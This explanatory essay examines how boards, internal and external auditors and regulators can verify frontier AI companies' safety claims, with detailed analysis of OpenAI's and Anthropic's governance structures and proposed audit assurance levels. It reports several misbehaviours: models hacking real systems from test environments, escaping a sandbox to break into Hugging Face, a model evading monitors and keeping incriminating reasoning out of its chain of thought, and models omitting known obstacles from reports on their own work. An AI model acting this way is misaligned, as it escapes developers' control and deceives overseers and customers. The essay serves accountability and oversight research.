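# How boards, auditors and regulators check what frontier AI companies say about safety and the future

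## What AI companies claim about safety and the future, and who can check it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, and most lists also include Meta and xAI. These companies often make public statements about how safe their models are, what precautions they take and what their future models will do. Customers, investors and governments act on those statements, but most of the evidence behind them stays inside the companies. Outsiders can use a released model, but they normally cannot see the training runs, the unreleased versions or the arguments that preceded a launch.

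### Facts, commitments and forecasts

Some claims are about the present. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, Anthropic wrote that "Sonnet 5 poses very low alignment risk", though a higher risk than earlier Sonnet models. Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts against the wishes of the people who build or use it. Evidence that would test the claim already existed when Anthropic made it, but two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was "very low".

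Statements about physical arrangements leave less room for judgement, but a company can still get them wrong without lying. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the company told its models they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, so if anyone had asked them in June whether the tests were sealed off, they would probably have sincerely said yes.

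A commitment is a promise about conduct. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI states, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the dangers they bring. OpenAI has since released a model that it places at Critical, the level above High. The release does not by itself break the promise, which allows deployment once the safeguards are good enough. Whether OpenAI has kept the promise therefore depends on what "sufficiently" means and who decides. Companies can also rewrite their promises. A panel of seven experts, convened for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold.

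Forecasts are even harder to check, since nobody can compare them with the facts until later, if at all. On 30 July 2026, at the end of its account of the hacking tests, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that with tighter controls and more research "this type of risk can be overcome". It gave no date, so no future incident would refute the statement. A prediction that a company's AI will carry out research unaided by a given year has a deadline, but the company still has to say what would count as research. Before the deadline, a checker can only assess whether the company believed its forecast and had reasonable grounds for it.

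Real statements often combine these kinds of claims. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). Once the change is in place, an engineer with access could verify it by checking the network settings. But the announcement is also a promise about every later training run, which a single inspection cannot verify.

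### Where the claims appear

AI companies make most of their commitments in safety frameworks, the published rules in which a company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published them by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Eight give conditions for halting a model's development.

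Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies to account. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company can also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. A claim that a model "meets our framework" is therefore incomplete unless the company says which framework it means.

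Claims about present facts appear mainly in system cards, the documents that companies publish with their models to report test results, known faults and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, the company's internal use of the models, and the models' abilities in biology, hacking and AI research. Companies revise these cards after publication. Two days after issuing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several results and noted a change to its description of one set of safeguards. OpenAI (2026) added a note to its card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch, because it had updated some of the alignment tests. Most of these edits look routine, but anyone checking a claim has to know which version of the card it came from.

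Some companies also publish risk reports, which argue at greater length about how dangerous their models are. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must issue a prospectus, and false statements in it carry particular legal risks. Many of the boldest forecasts appear in executives' essays and interviews, which are less formal.

### Why a company might misstate

Admitting a safety problem can delay a company's models and raise its costs. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, the company paused one stage of training for two weeks on models intended for release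 and put its largest planned training run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing cost of safety monitoring during development at 20%. OpenAI disclosed the problem and accepted the delays and expense, but a company with less cash, or with a rival about to launch, would have a stronger reason to describe the same findings more gently.

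Companies have incentives both to play up and to play down their models' capabilities and dangers, depending on the audience. Customers want a product that works, and OpenAI promises them "A new standard for professional work" in the headline of its launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in the system card that the models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing their own work, which is a serious fault for a customer who delegates professional work. The launch page does have a section on safety, so the difference is one of emphasis rather than concealment.

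A company's warning about AI can also advertise its product to investors, who look for growth. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes how, within a fortnight in mid-2026, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released new flagship models and filed confidential papers to sell shares. Stan sees a tension between the warnings and the filings, but it may be smaller than it seems, because a product that alarms its own maker sounds powerful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens by calling it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and announces in the next sentence that it has reached the Critical level for hacking. None of this shows that the warnings are insincere, but people tend to hear a warning as a statement against the company's interest, and it isn't necessarily one.

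The stakes are different with lawmakers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and that the bill cited the break-in. A company that expects this kind of response has a motive to understate danger, but it has a motive to overstate danger if it expects rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Companies also address their own staff, some of whom joined out of concern about AI and want to hear that the precautions are serious, while others joined out of ambition and want to hear that the breakthrough is close.

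A motive to mislead does not prove that a statement is false. The same expert panel judged that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This judgment is informed opinion about that gap, but it is weaker evidence that any particular statement was untrue.

### The checks, and what each one needs

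A company's board can question and replace executives, and it may have an internal audit unit that reports directly to it. External auditors examine a company's claims against a stated standard, and embedded evaluators do similar work with nearly the same access as an employee. Disclosure laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents to a government body. The general law against deception lets regulators, customers and shareholders act over false statements on any subject. Money, computing power and electricity limit what a company can build, so outsiders can compare a forecast with the resources it would need.

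To check an AI company's claims effectively, people need information about what happened and enough independence from whoever made the claim that they lose nothing by contradicting it. They also need the power to act on what they find, whether by stopping a release, publishing the finding or imposing a penalty. Having one of these does not make up for lacking another. An auditor who sees everything is of little use to the public if the company can keep the report secret, and a court with ample power may get the evidence years too late.

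SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how one outside check worked. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to the model three weeks before launch, including versions with some protective filters switched off. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. It found that an early version without the filters rarely refused one type of dangerous request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio had unusually good information and a fair degree of independence, but its power was more limited. It could report and publish its findings, though its summary mentions no right to delay the launch, and the fix depended on OpenAI's willingness to make it.

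### Testing one sentence

The *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, contains a claim that looks easy to check. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as" GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

A flag is an alarm from a monitoring system. Ignoring false alarms, the number of flags equals the number of bad acts multiplied by the share that the monitor catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 200 times and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, producing 160 flags. Astra would get 80 flags if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 200 times and the monitor caught only 40%. Astra's lower count alone therefore doesn't show whether it misbehaved less than Sol or was caught less often.

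The same overview gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors can read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that its other alignment tests also favour Astra. Both points support the innocent explanation, but neither measures how much the monitor missed in the 54,000 tasks.

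The overview also gives only the ratio of flags, not the raw counts needed to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. If Astra and an equally well-behaved model drew 15 flags between them, Astra would get five or fewer about 15% of the time by chance alone. If Astra drew 500 flags and the other model 1,000, chance would not explain the difference.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A director on that committee does not have to rerun the simulation, but would need the raw counts, the group's unedited advice, and an account of the monitor's weaknesses from someone whose career does not depend on the launch. The director would also need enough support on the board to delay a release if the answers were poor.

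The most useful step for an auditor would be to plant known examples of misbehaviour among both models' tasks and count how many the monitor catches. This would estimate the monitor's detection rate for each model, though planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones. The auditor would need the transcripts, the flagging rules and the definition of "higher-severity", as well as a contract that guarantees payment and the right to publish even if the result embarrasses OpenAI.

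A regulator first has to determine whether any law covers the sentence. If one does, the regulator needs authority to demand the records, staff who can interpret them and a penalty large enough to matter. Unlike the auditor, it may also need evidence of what OpenAI's employees knew on 3 September, because many legal rules treat an honest error differently from a deception.

An investor mostly wants to know whether the claim affects the company's value, for example whether customers would leave or a government would block sales if the monitor had simply missed more. Ordinary investors have only public documents and can act only by selling, voting or suing after the event, so they depend heavily on directors, auditors and regulators. They can still read the public documents in full. OpenAI published the halved number of flags and the evidence of evasion in the same overview, two items apart.

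## The case for relying on company boards

Directors can ask for the training records, unreleased models and internal advice that a frontier developer keeps from outsiders. The company cannot refuse by citing trade secrecy, because the information stays inside the company. An outside auditor usually has to negotiate for the same material, and a regulator may need a legal order.

Directors can also act early. A regulator or court normally needs evidence that somebody has broken a rule, and that evidence is often the damage itself. A board can hold back a model because it finds the safety argument unconvincing, or order changes to a system card before customers read it. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring.

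A board can also dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's briefly did with Sam Altman in 2023. It doesn't have to prove fraud or wait for a trial. An executive tempted to describe a model as safer than it is may fear dismissal more than a fine, which the company would pay.

Some public officials have accepted this case. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings describes new board arrangements at OpenAI as "reinforcing guardrails" around the technology. But the case depends on directors using their powers even when it costs shareholders money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make that more likely by changing what their directors must consider and who chooses them.

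### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Both companies are public benefit corporations, a form of for-profit company under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

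This duty allows directors to be cautious but does little to require it. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors have struck the balance properly if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. A board that delays a model for three months is therefore fairly safe from legal challenges by shareholders who wanted the revenue, but a board that saw the same test results and released the model on time is probably just as safe.

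Under the same law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is $2 million in shares when that is less than 2%. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, at which plaintiffs would need about 22,500 shares between them. Many investment funds could meet that condition. A customer who relied on a false safety claim could not sue this way, nor could a bystander whom the model harmed. Enforcement of the public purpose is therefore left to shareholders, whose profits may compete with it.

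Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The company wanted a further structure to provide that accountability. OpenAI also has a further structure, though it came about differently.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business that the nonprofit oversaw. In 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would end this oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits there. Since OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, she was in effect representing everyone.

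After more than a year of review, both officials agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October, describes these conditions most fully. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that can vote for directors.

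The condition that matters most for safety claims is that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues". This replaces the balancing duty in that area, so they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all. If the directors were deciding whether a monitor's blind spots were serious enough to delay a model, they could not treat the lost revenue as a reason to release it. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain singled out this rule as the most important gain in a settlement that it still considered contrary to the charitable mission.

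The Safety and Security Committee applies the rule to particular models. It belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's, and a contract between the two bodies gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. It can require extra precautions or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. This power matters because OpenAI writes those thresholds itself. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all of its board meetings and must receive everything the directors receive about safety.

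The attorney general of California also keeps some leverage. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its own special shares. The office can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about the agreement. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no express veto, and the Foundation's board remains free to give up the special shares.

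What the committee must approve also depends on the meaning of "safety and security", because its approval right covers only decisions that fall within that phrase. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Blocking the release of a dangerous model clearly counts. It is less clear whether the committee must approve a sentence on a launch page about how well the model behaves, or a decision to save computing power by monitoring fewer tests. If managers classify a decision as commercial, shareholders' interests again become a factor.

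### The same people on two boards

Critics object that the Foundation is mostly supervising itself. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which campaigners published a year after the settlement, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. A director who approves a launch for the company may later have to judge for the Foundation whether it was too hasty. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run firms that OpenAI presents on its website as customers.

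The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. The memorandum required one Foundation-only director besides Kolter within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners call this the bare minimum.

A defender of the arrangement can reply that the overlap does least harm on safety questions. There, a director must consider only the mission on either board, so the two roles should not conflict. Directors who sit in the company's meetings also hear about delays, budgets and rivals first-hand, while a wholly separate board would depend on what executives chose to tell it. The memorandum also provides for yearly training on the duties of each role.

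This is a good reply on the law, but it largely fails to address the directors' motives. A director who wants the revenue can sincerely conclude that an early release also serves humanity, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise release first, and an outsider would find it hard to show that the money had changed the decision. The committee's independence is also limited. Its authority comes from a resolution that the Foundation's board passed in September 2024, so the full board, with its nine shared members, could presumably narrow that authority, though the attorney general would get notice of any material change. Kolter and Christiano can ask awkward questions and put their objections on record, but they cannot outvote the other nine.

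### Who decides what at Anthropic

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, choose a majority of its directors. The company divides the other powers among several classes of shares, and no charity controls it.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | Yes |
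| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

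The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, as Zinner explains, and the trust fills the other four. With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can choose all three general directors without any public votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow the public vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning to buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company but have almost no vote, which matters because both also do business with Anthropic and gain when it grows.

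Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model and the trustees believe the company is overstating the model's safety. The trustees cannot stop the launch themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus lets them offer advice but denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, who are free to disagree because directors owe legal duties to the company rather than to whoever elected them. If the directors did disagree, the trustees could replace them, but the model might already be on sale by then.

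If the trust's directors ordered a delay and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, they could dismiss him. The founders could not use their 50.1% to prevent this, because directors, not shareholders, appoint executives. The founders also could not vote out the trust's directors. At most, they could keep Amodei on the board in one of their own three seats, but the other four directors could outvote him.

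The founders would then have to change or end the trust itself, and Anthropic has always left a way to do so. The trust's designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe". One route in an older company charter required 85% of the voting power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, Fortune (2026) still wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

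The rules changed again before the company went public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no override in the charter Anthropic adopted that September, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The October prospectus then introduced the founders' and employees' shares. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

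If neither the founders nor the trustees backed down, the staff would therefore decide the outcome. The founders could use this route to override the trust and end the delay if the staff sided with them, but not if the staff sided with the trustees. The staff's choice is hard to predict because many employees own shares and would gain from a launch, but some of the same people joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI.

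The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three trust-elected directors and three others. The charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei could have cast the deciding vote to approve a launch, though not to save his own job. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement.

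The trustees are protected from the founders because they choose their own successors, who serve renewable one-year terms. But before choosing a successor, they must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq would normally require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules.

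The balance would shift if the founders left. Their special share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks set up for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October, its four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

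### The contrast with Alphabet and Meta

An ordinary company has no such trust or foundation. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a standard Delaware corporation under its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022). Its directors can act on safety, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But they have no separate public purpose to serve if caution would cost shareholders more than it saves them, and no outside body protects the seat of a director who insists on delay.

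Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Shares with unequal votes are now common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Zuckerberg, who is Meta's chief executive, could replace the board if it tried to dismiss him over a misleading safety claim. Anthropic's founders have a similar majority on general matters, but it gives them no control over four of the seven board seats.

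### How internal audit would inform a board

A board's powers are of little use if its members learn only what executives tell them. In October 2026 the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is likely to read training logs himself. Banks and large listed companies deal with this problem through internal audit, a unit that examines the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a frontier developer could set one up.

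The auditors begin by studying the organisation and ranking its risks. They then draw up an "audit universe", a list of everything they could usefully examine. The chief audit executive, who heads the unit, proposes a plan for the coming months. The board approves the plan, so executives cannot keep an awkward subject off it on their own. The auditors then carry out the work and report what they find.

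Gomez and colleagues divide what can be audited into three layers. An audit of the model itself checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful answers when someone tries to get round them. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. An audit of governance examines who can approve a release, who can override a warning and whether bad news reaches the board.

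Audit results stay useful for longer at some layers than at others. Findings about a model go out of date quickly as users discover new ways around its safeguards. Auditing a model also needs scarce specialists and may delay a launch. Governance changes slowly, so auditing it costs less and the findings last longer. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would pass between yearly model audits. They recommend auditing different layers at different intervals.

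The choice of evidence matters just as much. Until July 2026, Anthropic wrongly believed that its hacking tests had no connection to the internet. An auditor checking that claim could have read the policy requiring sealed tests, studied the design of the test environment, interviewed the staff who ran it, or examined the network logs and tried to reach an outside website from within. The policy and the interviews would have supported the claim, because the staff sincerely believed it. Only the technical evidence was likely to expose the mistake. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face suggests another technical check, which is to look for monitoring records. According to Not For Private Gain, the company has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved, so an auditor would have found no such records.

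The board would receive a statement, with evidence, about whether particular controls work, not a verdict that a model is safe. In the hacking example, directors might learn from the report that the tests were not sealed, how the auditors knew, and what the managers proposed to do about it. They could then compare that finding with a draft system card and strike out any false sentences before publication.

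Technical evidence is also the most sensitive kind, which affects who should audit it. The company's own employees know its systems and are less likely to leak them, but their careers depend on the firm. Outsiders are more independent, but each one who sees the code or the model adds a security risk. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with an employee as chief audit executive and outside specialists doing some of the work. Sensitive material could stay in a secure room, or the company could limit how long auditors can access it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work, that none of this fully solves the problem of independence in a company dominated by its founders.

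Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they had found little evidence of anyone checking frontier developers' governance as a whole, or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Companies mostly hired outsiders to test particular models or certify their information security. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to assign responsibility for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit unit could do this, but the code doesn't require one.

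OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably get such a unit if the Foundation wanted it to. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. Kolter and his colleagues on the committee are part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired several people to work on grants.

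## The case for independent audits

Internal auditors can give a board an accurate account of a company's controls, but customers, investors and lawmakers usually see only what the company chooses to publish. Companies have good reasons to keep some of the evidence private, because training methods are commercially valuable and a detailed description of a safeguard can help someone get around it. An external audit lets people outside the company examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions.

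Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a public document can leave out. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this sentence with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader could easily have assumed the factor was further below two.

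METR could question Anthropic's conclusions because it had the private version of the company's Risk Report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

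Testing a finished product from outside does not fill this gap. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, makes this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. A model can also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere a model runs.

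### Why an honest company would want an audit

Safety monitoring is expensive, as OpenAI has found. A rival could skip it, still publicly claim careful oversight, and keep the money. If customers cannot tell the two companies apart, they cannot reward the careful one, and caution becomes a competitive disadvantage, a problem economists call adverse selection. An audit would let the careful company prove its claims, which its rival could not do.

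Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this argument central to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for such audits. They expect several groups to benefit. A hospital or government agency could rely on one shared audit instead of investigating each model itself. Insurers, some of whom now exclude harm from AI altogether, would get better information for pricing their policies. If a model later caused harm, a business that had used it could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care. Developers would learn about faults before customers did. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have already found problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed.

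The paper has more than forty authors, several of whom work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These authors know the practical difficulties well, but their employers would gain from greater demand for audits.

The benefit to honest companies depends on wide participation. If only one developer accepts audits, it bears the cost while its rivals' refusal looks normal. Once most developers accept them, customers will start to ask what the others are hiding. An honest company that expects a poor result still has a reason to refuse, so the companies that volunteer will tend to be those that need audits least.

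### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as two activities, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". In verification, the auditor checks whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. In evaluation, the auditor measures the company's systems and practices against a standard, which may come from the company's own policies, regulations or industry best practice. A company could pass verification but fail evaluation if, for example, it truthfully stated that it tests every model for two days before release when good practice would require two weeks.

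The definition covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. If a model refuses every request for help with hacking, an auditor who tested only the model would report a strong safeguard. But the company's engineers might use a version without the safeguard, or a thief might be able to copy the model and remove the safeguard. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. To avoid it, they want audits to cover a company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

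They also list four kinds of danger an audit should cover: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, failures of information security, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The researchers compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. The list deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, because no single company's records would reveal much about them.

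Findings about a model go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

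Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much the auditors checked and how much they took on trust. Each step up requires more access, time and money.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the highest level reached in practice when they wrote, and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. METR (2026) later did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted version of the company's report. METR published the review on 12 March, about a month after the date of the first version it examined.

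At AAL-2, auditors use more private information and rely less on the company's statements, and they also examine risks across the whole organisation. The researchers set this level as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. At AAL-3, auditors would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and check more of the evidence directly. At AAL-4, they should be able to rule out any deception large enough to affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically or organisationally feasible.

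The claim "no model weights have been stolen" illustrates the differences. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The methods below are examples of what an auditor might do at each level.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the company's security policy and its list of known incidents, and question the security staff. This might expose a contradiction, such as an unexplained download that appears in the incident list but not in the company's summary. Otherwise, the auditor could conclude that the company's account was coherent and that the documents it supplied mentioned no theft. The auditor would probably miss a theft that the company had failed to notice, or a page that it had left out.

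At AAL-2, the auditor would list everyone who could reach the weights, choose whom to interview, and examine the original access and network logs. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the company limits outgoing traffic from the relevant servers to 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 100 days to copy them over the network, so the auditor should look for a small, steady leak lasting months as well as sudden bursts. If the auditor found neither, it could report no sign of theft in those systems during the period the logs cover, assuming the logs were genuine and the list of servers complete.

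An AAL-3 audit would test those assumptions. The auditor could compare the logs with records from network equipment that the company's staff could not edit, search for copies of the weights on unlisted machines, and try to steal dummy files without warning the security team. If the alarms caught all of 20 attempts, the system might still miss up to about 14% of similar thefts, at 95% confidence. The auditor could therefore say roughly how unlikely an undetected theft is, though a real thief might use a method the auditor had not thought of.

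At AAL-4, the conclusion would have to hold even if the company were trying to fool the auditor, perhaps with forged logs or an undisclosed data centre. The auditor would need evidence that the company could not fake, such as continuous independent measurements from all its computing hardware. That evidence would justify saying that the company was not hiding a theft, but not quite the original claim, because a skilled spy could have deceived both the company and the auditor.

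### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, companies kept considerable control over what outside evaluators published. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post. Anthropic could have vetoed or removed any part of a review that METR published in October, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But readers of such a review cannot know whether a company vetoed others.

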